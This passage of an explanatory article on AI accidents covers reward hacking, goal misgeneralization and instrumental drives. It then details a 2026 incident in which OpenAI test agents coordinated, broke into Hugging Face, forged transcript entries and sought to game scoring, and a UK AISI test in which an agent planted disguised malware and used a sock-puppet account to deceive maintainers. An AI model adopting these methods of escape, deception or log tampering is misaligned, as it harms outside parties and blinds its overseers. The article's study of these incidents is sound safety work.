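# Accidents in the Development of Artificial General Intelligence as a Possible Cause of Catastrophe or Human Extinction

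## What an AI accident is and how one could become a catastrophe

An AI accident is harm caused by an AI system behaving in a way that neither its developers nor its users intended. Most such accidents are limited, as when a self-driving car misreads a road and hits something. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expected the harm to grow as machine learning moved into cars, financial markets, power plants, hospitals and weapons. A larger worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence, a system far better than the best people at nearly all of it. Either might cause a catastrophe, at worst human extinction, even though the people who built and ran it meant no harm.

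### Accident, misuse and structural harm

People commonly divide harm from AI into misuse and accidents. In misuse, someone uses a working system to do harm, such as by faking a video of a politician. In an accident, the system itself behaves in ways people did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that this division leaves out structural harm, in which the technology works as designed and nobody misuses it, but it does damage by changing the situation in which people act. Their example is one reading of the origins of the First World War, in which Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and so pushed even defensive states towards war. AI that tracked missiles and submarines much better could similarly make nuclear states afraid of losing their ability to strike back, and so readier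 to escalate early in a crisis. Replacing one careless person would change little in such a case. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

Real cases mix these categories. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The death was an accident because nobody intended it, but much of its cause was structural.

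Some people dislike the word "accident" because it sounds like an excuse. In the comments on a LessWrong post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the word carries plenty of blame when applied to a product on the market, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and hold Boeing responsible. Here, "accident" means only that people did not intend the harm, and they may still have been negligent.

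### Where unintended behaviour comes from

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The trained model is a very large set of numbers called weights. In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions, a scoring rule assigns rewards to the results, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that received higher rewards become more likely. Language models first learn to predict text, and developers then use reinforcement learning to make them helpful and good at tasks. No one writes a purpose into the weights in a form that a person could read back, so developers have to infer any purpose the model has from the scoring rule and the behaviour they observe.

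A model with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line can work as an agent, taking many actions in sequence towards a task with little or no human input. Errors are then more serious, because an agent can do damage directly, for example by deleting a database, whereas a chatbot's mistake is in text that a reader can ignore.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users want it to pursue. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes two ways reward training can produce it. The scoring rule can be wrong, or the rule can be right and the model can still learn to pursue something else. Both can happen in the same system.

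The standard example of a wrong rule comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. They assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

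DeepMind (2020) explained the boat's behaviour as a side effect of "shaping" rewards, which are small rewards given along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that each position has a value Φ and a move earns Φ(new position) − Φ(old position), ignoring any discount on later rewards. These differences cancel around a closed loop, so circling would earn nothing. The points for targets did not cancel, so the boat could keep collecting them by circling in the lagoon.

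Correcting the rule is not always enough. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left and dodges enemies on the way to a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, as the researchers intended. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward alone could not distinguish between them.

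Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent earns little of the intended reward R in a new setting, yet it acts capably, as if it were maximising some other reward R′. Their formal test compares how probable the agent's path τ is under a policy directed at some goal, p_agt(τ), and under a policy with no goal, p_dev(τ). The agent counts as having learned the wrong goal if it earns little of R and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). The test concerns behaviour and does not show that the agent desires anything. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin. This is in some tension with Langosco and colleagues' results, because their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have if it had been invisible.

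In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the result. But the researchers knew which two goals the training had to distinguish because they had built the ambiguity themselves. A developer training a general-purpose agent does not have a list of the goals that training might fail to distinguish.

A capable system with the wrong goal can do more damage than a broken one. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did little. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent navigated the obstacles well but followed the new bot and collected so many penalties that it would have scored better by doing nothing. *The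 Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that improving a system's ability to predict the world normally reduces its errors, but if its goal is wrong, the improvement can make it better at reaching that goal.

Instrumental goals are another source of unintended behaviour, and they can arise even from a harmless goal. These are goals, such as gaining resources, gaining access or staying in operation, that are pursued because they help with many other goals. Unlike the boat and the coin, the example in a Scientific American article is a thought experiment, in which a robot's only directive is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee once someone has switched it off, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch, although nobody programmed it to preserve itself.

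### The five steps from fault to catastrophe

None of these toy systems hurt anyone. For unintended behaviour to end in a catastrophe, five things have to happen.

1. Unintended behaviour arises.
2. It gets past containment. Containment includes the sandbox (an isolated computing environment meant to keep a system's actions from affecting anything outside it), limits on access, and the people who check the system's work.
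3. It spreads or persists, for example because the model sets up copies of itself on other computers, so that switching off one machine no longer ends it.
4. The system gains the means to do large-scale harm, such as control of infrastructure or weapons, or people who will act for it.
5. Correction fails or comes too late. At the extreme this is loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down the system.

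If any one of these steps fails to happen, the harm is smaller. Bad behaviour that never leaves a sandbox gives researchers a finding but does no damage outside it. An agent that gets out but leaves no copies or other lasting foothold can be stopped by turning off the server. One that spreads widely but cannot do serious damage causes disruption and expense, as many computer worms have. If an agent does serious damage before people stop it, the result is a disaster from which the world can recover. The steps can happen in a different order, and people can complete some of them themselves. For example, an army that connects an AI system to its weapons has removed it from containment and given it the means to do serious damage before anything goes wrong.

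An ordinary software fault usually stops early because a bug cannot work around whatever blocks it. A faulty payroll program pays the wrong salaries until someone notices and restores the old version. A faulty program can do great harm if it already controls something dangerous, but the harm is roughly limited to the systems it is connected to. A capable agent is different because the skills that make it useful, such as finding another route when the first one fails, also help with the later steps. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached beyond their test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

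The chance of a catastrophe is the product of the chances of the five steps, each estimated assuming the earlier ones have happened. For illustration, if each chance were one in ten, the product would be one in 100,000, and if each were eight in ten, it would be about one in three. It is risky to take reassurance from multiplying five small numbers, because the abilities that let a system get past its containment also make it more likely to be able to spread and resist correction.

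The damage also falls into four levels of severity. A disaster may kill many people, but it stays within a region or an industry, and the rest of the world can help to rebuild. A global catastrophe does severe damage across the world but leaves survivors who can recover. Permanent disempowerment means that people have lost the ability to direct their own future and cannot regain it, though many of them may be alive and even comfortable. Extinction means that nobody survives. "Existential catastrophe" covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment, in line with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which is based on humanity's "potential for future desirable development" (quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014). The death toll is therefore a poor guide to severity, because a global catastrophe could kill billions without being existential, while permanent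 disempowerment might kill few.

Accidents in the existential grades differ from the rest because nobody can learn from them afterward. Shah and colleagues also modeled this on a small scale by rewarding an agent for chopping trees in a world where trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was unskilled, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it usually cleared the forest and its reward collapsed. It learned to chop sustainably only after a long barren period. In versions where an empty forest could not regrow, the agent drove the trees extinct, and nothing it learned afterward could restore them.

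### Early history of the idea

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described several of these steps in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He started from checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning. He thought people could understand what such machines were doing, but perhaps only long after the machines had finished. A bottle factory set to maximise production could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A learning machine in charge of nuclear war would have to train on war games, because getting enough experience from real nuclear wars would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules of the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points. Wiener concluded that when people cannot intervene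 in time, they need to be certain beforehand that they have given the machine the purpose they actually want and not just "a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener's machines were fast and literal-minded, but not necessarily cleverer than people. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, considered one that was. Good argued that a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In a passage that Bostrom reprints in *Superintelligence* (2014), Good calls this machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought human survival depended on building the machine early, but by 1970 he doubted that an off switch would be enough. In a passage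 collected in lukeprog's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early arguments, Good imagines a machine that recommends its own operators, sees that they are well paid, and later replaces them with robots.

Good did not explain why a machine would do that. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, offered a reason that did not depend on malice or on any particular goal. A robot built only to play chess can't play when it is switched off, so it will act to stay on. More computers and energy would let it play more and better chess, so it will try to get them. If someone changes its goal, it will play less chess, so it will protect the goal too.

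*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) objects that an algorithm's goal has no meaning outside the search space its designers gave it. A chess program compares chess moves, so it will never consider its power cable, however much computing power it has. This seems right for chess programs, but the objection is much weaker for an agent that can run commands and send messages, because its possible actions already include ones that affect computers and people.

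Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, avoided the word because most people have good reason to file a tax return but no drive to do so. Bostrom split the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a system will not become benevolent just by becoming more intelligent. This is a claim about what is possible, not about what developers will build. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. This second thesis has exceptions. Software that can copy itself exactly may have no reason to protect any one copy, and an agent might change its own goals so that others will trust its promises. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later based their argument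 about human extinction on reasoning of this kind.

*Superintelligence* added a reason to distrust good test results. The excerpt published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* describes a scenario in which people learn from years of experience with cars and military robots that smarter systems are safer. Researchers then test a far more general AI in a sandbox, see it cooperate, and let it out. Bostrom argues that a weak system with the wrong goal has the same reason to cooperate as a safe one, until it is strong enough that nobody can stop it. He calls this change the treacherous turn and summarizes the lesson as "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". The argument assumes that the system can plan that far ahead and hide its plan. A less able system might try to act outside its sandbox while people can still stop it, giving them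 a warning shot, a limited accident that reveals a danger before a much larger accident happens.

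## The OpenAI test agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

Over a few days in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI had given each agent a hacking exercise in its own sandbox, and the agents attacked Hugging Face to try to score well. About 1,200 of them had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own test until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

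### A test with impossible tasks

The exercise came from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each task names one program and one flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. The agent was told in its instructions that it would fail if it got in any other way. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the most its models could do.

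Some of these tasks are unintentionally impossible. Not every flaw gives an attacker a way in, and it can be hard to tell which ones do. One agent was assigned a flaw whose output the program discarded, so exploiting it could not lead to the flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that roughly 30 to 40 percent of the targets are impossible, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report on an outside inquiry by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

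In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gave a lower figure. Its models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. OpenAI's figure may be lower because its scoring checked only the flag, so a model that got the flag by a forbidden route would still have counted as correct. The trouble started with the tasks that the models could not solve. Unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

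The agents rarely gave up. About 95 percent of those in the attack ran on an internal research model, never meant for release, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Some agents had budgets large enough to work for days. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason more were more likely to end up on the message board.

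### From the first notes to the break-in

OpenAI kept many of its agents off the internet but let them install software from a package server inside the company. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked documents that it could not open. It attacked the package server to try to reach the documents, but failed and happened to leave a file behind. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein data file. It worked out that other agents might have the file and left a note on the server asking them to upload it. From 13 May, other agents found such notes and began to write their own. They could do this without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

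By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, drawing partly on what they had read in the notes. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access around that time. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

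On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the server down. Security staff then found the administrator-level break-in, fixed the vulnerability behind it and rebuilt the server, which also erased the agents' message board. People at OpenAI had seen the board in May and again in June, but the leaders in charge of the July response did not know how much the agents had been communicating or why it mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Testing resumed on 7 July.

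Agents were back on the internet within about a day, and by the evening of 8 July they had a new message board. On 9 July they took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for later attacks. The next day an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins exposed online and posted them for the others. Early on 11 July the same agent made a Hugging Face server return internal files. By late afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's machines, and in under 13 hours they went from one small process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

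Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions in the attack and found that most of them "went nowhere" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). A human intruder who failed that often would run out of patience or time, but the agents could try many routes at once, and whenever one of them found something that worked, it told the rest.

Nobody has explained why the attack faded. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and by early that morning all eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped. METR thinks that some outside process killed the runs, since the agents had not been discussing a common deadline. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later, still without knowing whose agents they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous AI system. The company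 had used AI to detect and reconstruct the attack. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), it first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the analysis of malicious code, so it switched to GLM, an openly available model.

Meanwhile, agents had gone back to attacking OpenAI itself. On 13 July they stole a key that let them create administrator logins for the package server. On 19 July, after those agents had been stopped, others running on a different internal model found key material that the first group had left in the server's storage and used it to get administrator access again. Just after noon UTC that day, unusual activity involving the server's credentials set off an alert at OpenAI. Agents then gained control of a research cluster that afternoon, before responders began shutting down the tests at 17:37.

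OpenAI learned of the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the logins after its own systems were broken into. OpenAI (2026) made its part in the incident public on 21 July.

### The damage

Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They collected keys to databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging system. They copied some private datasets and put parts of them in public repositories. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but the change never went into use.

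Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its software supply chain or the public models and datasets on its site. Other developers build on files from the site, so tampering could have spread the damage much further. Hugging Face reported this finding on 16 July, early in its investigation, but OpenAI's later technical report describes no tampering either.

At OpenAI, agents knocked out the package server, read 956 stored passwords and keys, and may have exposed part of a research system to the internet. They had planted a doctored program on the server under a trusted name, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other test had loaded it. The company reported no effect on customer data or its products. Outside OpenAI and Hugging Face, agents used exposed logins to get into four accounts on four services during the attack, and a few more accounts in other tests.

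Nobody was hurt. The models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, and the attack shrank when those runs ended. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". The description fits in that agents got past real defences at two companies, but they targeted Hugging Face only because they thought it might hold something useful for a test. They were not trying to do damage, and at least one took care to avoid it.

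### The outside investigation

Most of what is known about the agents' reasoning comes from Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between late July and mid-August. Cotra has also described how a hidden AI operation inside an AI company could lead to a takeover.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but used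 about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that they wanted to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

OpenAI initially selected about 285 transcripts for the investigators. These logs of what single agents wrote and did covered only about 30 percent of the activity related to the attack. After the investigators pointed this out, OpenAI invited them back to work on a much fuller set of about 1,300 transcripts. To check this set, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the exact action that had produced each one, which they found for 93 of them.

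Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the investigators handed most of the analysis to AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They missed data, made up differences between datasets, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case an attacker had given malicious code a harmless-looking label, and the AI analyst's write-up did not make clear that the label was deceptive. METR could not rule out that its AI analysts had lied. One researcher jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

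The order of events and the number of messages come from server records, and the two companies' evidence matches on the stolen logins and on when Hugging Face cut the agents off. Findings about why the agents acted, or about things they rarely did, depend much more on what GPT-5.6 Sol detected.

### How the agents worked together

The main message board began on the evening of 8 July, when the agent whose flaw had led nowhere asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined in.

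About ten hours after the board started, another agent joined with the same task as the board's founder and a much bigger budget. The founder sent it its notes, and the new agent became the board's main organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those sent while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this agent. Some agents looked for ways into other systems, some searched for logins, and some mostly coordinated.

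The agents also made up rules as they went along. An agent could announce that it "owned" a piece of shared equipment, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. When the board became crowded, agents set up personal mailboxes. On 13 July, after one agent had posted under another's name by mistake, they began signing important messages cryptographically. But one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and went ahead when none did. Another group ignored repeated requests to pause and kept blocking other agents' work.

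METR judged that the agents together reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even over a long run. It was less sure how much the coordination helped overall. The agents also looked for a general way to get past the scoring system but never found one.

Some experiments required an agent to risk its own result. The agents were trying to learn how the scoring program worked, but it ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down. An agent could leave behind a script that reported to the board when scoring began, which might help the other agents but not the one that left it. In another experiment, an agent would crash its own target program to try to make an easier version load in its place. If that failed, the agent had almost certainly lost its chance to pass.

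Organisers looked for volunteers among agents that were nearly out of budget, and sometimes pressed them to agree. One organiser asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath", and another told a reluctant agent that the information would "save hundreds". In one early experiment, an agent agreed to try something that might crash it permanently and promised to report back, but it sent no more messages. The other agents soon warned everyone not to repeat the test.

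The language makes the volunteering sound nobler than it was, because many of the volunteers thought they could no longer pass and so had little to lose. One with a very large budget left argued that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and concluded that sacrifice was rational. The agent that had invented the reporting script removed its own copy minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its score too high. Still, the agents shared discoveries freely even when they got nothing back, and the investigators did not notice any that used the others' work without contributing.

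An agent could abandon its original task to help the group. One wrote in its reasoning that it had started on an exploit challenge and "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". OpenAI describes a second agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems, recognised that nobody had authorised it to harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. One researcher suggested to the investigators that the agents may have treated such messages as instructions, since OpenAI had trained them to work with other agents in some settings.

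Once the attack was under way, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents then active on the board took part. Most of the agents that found the board had already been looking for a way to cheat, so this figure does not show what an average agent would do. But it suggests that testing agents one at a time could badly underestimate what they will do in a group.

### The check that did not exist

The agents had solved their original problem on the first night. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full investigation, within about four hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and confirmed that they could produce the right one for any task, so they could have submitted the flags and stopped.

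They held back because some of them had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring system would also check their transcripts to see whether they had used the intended flaw. An agent that had already seen its flag considered itself "poisoned", because the evidence was in its transcript. The agents therefore spent the following days looking for ways to make a cheat look honest. They tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, alter their transcripts, and interfere with the scoring itself.

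The agents turned to Hugging Face as a place that might hold clues. In its first announcement, OpenAI described them as intent on stealing test solutions, but METR found more interest in the scoring system. Its AI analysts examined 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour and could assign each agent several motives. They found that 97 were interested in the scoring system, which was the main motive for about 60, and 89 were interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, which was the main motive for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. Even so, METR's account explains the attack better, because many of the agents already had the flag and were convinced that no legitimate solution existed.

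OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. It scored only the flag, so an agent could have received full marks on 8 July by submitting the answer it had worked out. OpenAI calls this a "failed metagame". Metagaming means reasoning about how you will be scored in a test or in training. Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which exploited a scoring rule that existed, these agents broke into another company because of a rule they had only read about.

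Telling the agents how the scoring worked might well have prevented this attack, but the agents would still have cheated, and OpenAI would have overestimated how good its models were at hacking.

### What the agents knew and what they hid

Models like these write out their reasoning before they act, in text called a chain of thought. Statements here about what an agent believed or wanted are shorthand for what it wrote in that text and what it then did. The chains of thought leave little doubt that the agents knew they were breaking the rules. The investigators found no case in which an agent decided that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task, but to save time they searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this.

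One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One recognised another agent's work as malicious and refused to take part. Another had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to do either, citing "huge ethical risks", but carried on using other stolen logins.

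In the oddest case, an agent working from the hacked Modal application found that it could email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access. Unsure whether this was proper, it consulted the board. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent obeyed. By then both had probably taken part in a large break-in. Their training had evidently taught them some limits, which they applied to the email while ignoring much more serious ones.

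A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered telling a human, less than half a percent, and none that did. Some agents reasoned that reporting was not their job. Others saw no way to reach anyone and did not look for one. Some raised their concerns with other agents on the message board instead. The AI analysts that searched the transcripts could have missed cases, but they were less likely to miss an actual report to OpenAI than a passing thought.

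The agents also falsified some of their records. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and the method spread on the board. At least 96 of the transcripts, just over 7 percent, contain false entries. All those investigators found were small, obvious tests. In one, an agent appeared to print "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". More skilful forgeries would have been harder to find. Agents also tried to delete earlier parts of their transcripts, but the investigators saw no sign that they had succeeded by 13 July.

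OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but METR found false outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI had given it. These accounts are hard to reconcile. Part of the explanation may be that an agent had to set up the false outputs with commands that were themselves recorded, so a careful reader could tell that something was wrong. But a monitor that relied on the later entries would have been misled.

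As far as anyone can tell, the agents were trying to fool the scoring system, not people. Their reasoning about tampering almost always concerned the scorer, and few seemed to care whether a human was watching. The clearest attempts to mislead people targeted Hugging Face, for example by giving malicious code a dull description. The focus on the scorer is somewhat reassuring about the agents' intentions, but a false record meant for the scorer misleads a human investigator just as well.

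### OpenAI's four causes

OpenAI identified four patterns behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals. To find out where these patterns came from, OpenAI reviewed records of its training runs and used AI monitors to search the chains of thought.

The clearest evidence concerns reward hacking. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the set-up, copied the original into its answer and received the reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site, which had no way to set the time. The agent took full control of the machine, used this to change the time and was also rewarded. During one of the training runs that fed into the main model, agents increasingly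 often probed systems they were supposed to leave alone.

Both examples resemble what happened in July. In each case, an agent could not do a task as intended and looked for something else to exploit, because it had learned that this is often rewarded. The ExploitGym runs were evaluations, which measure a model without changing its weights, so the agents were acting on habits that earlier training had strengthened.

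OpenAI trains its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool, and believes that they carried this habit over to settings where the tool was switched off. In the training run that it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents passing each other data, rose sharply. The models' behaviour looks much like that of the CoinRun agent that learned to run to the right. Working with others had been useful in training, and the models had not learned that it was acceptable only through the official channel.

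The two rewarded examples make it plausible that these habits caused the attack, but the rising rates in training do not prove it. OpenAI looked for the habits after the attack, using monitors it had adjusted to find this kind of behaviour. It is also the only source for this explanation, and the outside investigators were not allowed to study training.

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that needed impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents to coincide. It also points out that the agents lacked the instructions and safeguards that its customers' agents have. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by more than 99 percent when they ran with the set-up and instructions of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. If that result holds up, the same model can be far safer or more dangerous depending on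 how people run it.

However, each of those conditions is fairly ordinary. Broken tasks are common in large training runs, as OpenAI acknowledges, and developers want agents that can work for a long time and cooperate. Several researchers told the investigators that the models involved had been improvising message boards since at least May, and METR notes that agents from other companies have done the same.

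## The UK government's cyber test and other cases of agents acting outside their instructions

Twelve days after Hugging Face locked out the last of OpenAI's agents, AI agents in a British government test began attacking strangers on the internet. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for dangerous abilities, was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where agents practise breaking in. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July 2026 that the testers had not authorised. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the Hugging Face attack, took the other two.

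### An attempt to plant malware in an open-source project

The agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag. Their instructions named the networks they were allowed to attack and several systems they had to leave alone. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. But nobody told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet, as OpenAI (2026) noted in its account of the test.

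One Mythos 5 agent searched the web for words connected with the exercise and found an unrelated open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent mistook the project for part of the target and, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, mistook two real developers for people it could legitimately attack. It then proposed a change to the project's code that looked like a bug fix but contained hidden malware. If the maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, had accepted the change, the malware could have reached anyone who used the project.

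The agent also emailed both maintainers under invented names, sent them files, and planted instructions meant to trick the AI tools that programmers use. To mislead any later AI agent, it left a fake automated notice that the project had already approved the change. It opened a second GitHub account, posing as a different person, to vouch for the first.

A member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malware. The agent denied this and edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It used its second account to claim that it had read the code and found nothing wrong, then used the first to thank the second for the "independent verification". The agent had planned to delay the second reply by a few minutes so that the two would not look coordinated, according to passages of AISI's technical report that the software developer Simon Willison (2026)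 reproduced on his blog. A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused to approve it.

AISI found no real-world harm, but it judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. People had been careful, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

It is unclear how much of this the agent took for fiction. *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, an article in the AI newsletter *Obsolete*, recounts that the agent ruled out one attack method early on because it would mean "causing real-world harm". It then went back and forth over whether it was in a simulation. Eventually it wrote, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine," and carried on with the attack. AISI calls the evidence mixed and can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Cyber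 ranges are full of invented companies and staff, so it would not be absurd for an agent to treat two programmers as characters in the exercise. But that does not easily explain what it did after writing that the GitHub it was using was real.

AISI thinks the agent did all this simply to solve the exercise. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that there was no solution within the rules, much as some ExploitGym tasks had no solution at all. But agents also misbehaved in other runs, where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had not forbidden the agents to manipulate people, because it assumed that a model with alignment training, which is meant to make models honest and harmless, would not need to be told.

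The test had no limit on where the agents could connect and no live monitoring. AISI already used network limits in all its other evaluations. It had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. Its general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network on the morning of 28 July, about three days after the activity began. Staff stopped every run within an hour.

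Of the two main models, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in a larger share of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one of its 35 runs (about 3 percent), so the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions must have been among Mythos 5's 43 (about 21 percent). The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 combined runs, though some may have lacked the skill to take such actions. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by one agent, so they are not 19 independent signs of how Mythos 5 behaves.

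AISI had meant each agent to work alone, but two other Mythos 5 agents and the GPT-5.6 Sol agent came across the accounts and files that the first agent had left on GitHub and worked out how to use them. The first agent could have shut them out, but instead it wrote rules for sharing and asked the others to pass on any answer they found, since this would be "zero cost to you, huge help to others". Another Mythos 5 agent noticed that GitHub limited the total number of requests the agents could make, and considered using up the allowance just before the others needed it.

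### The tests connected to the internet by mistake

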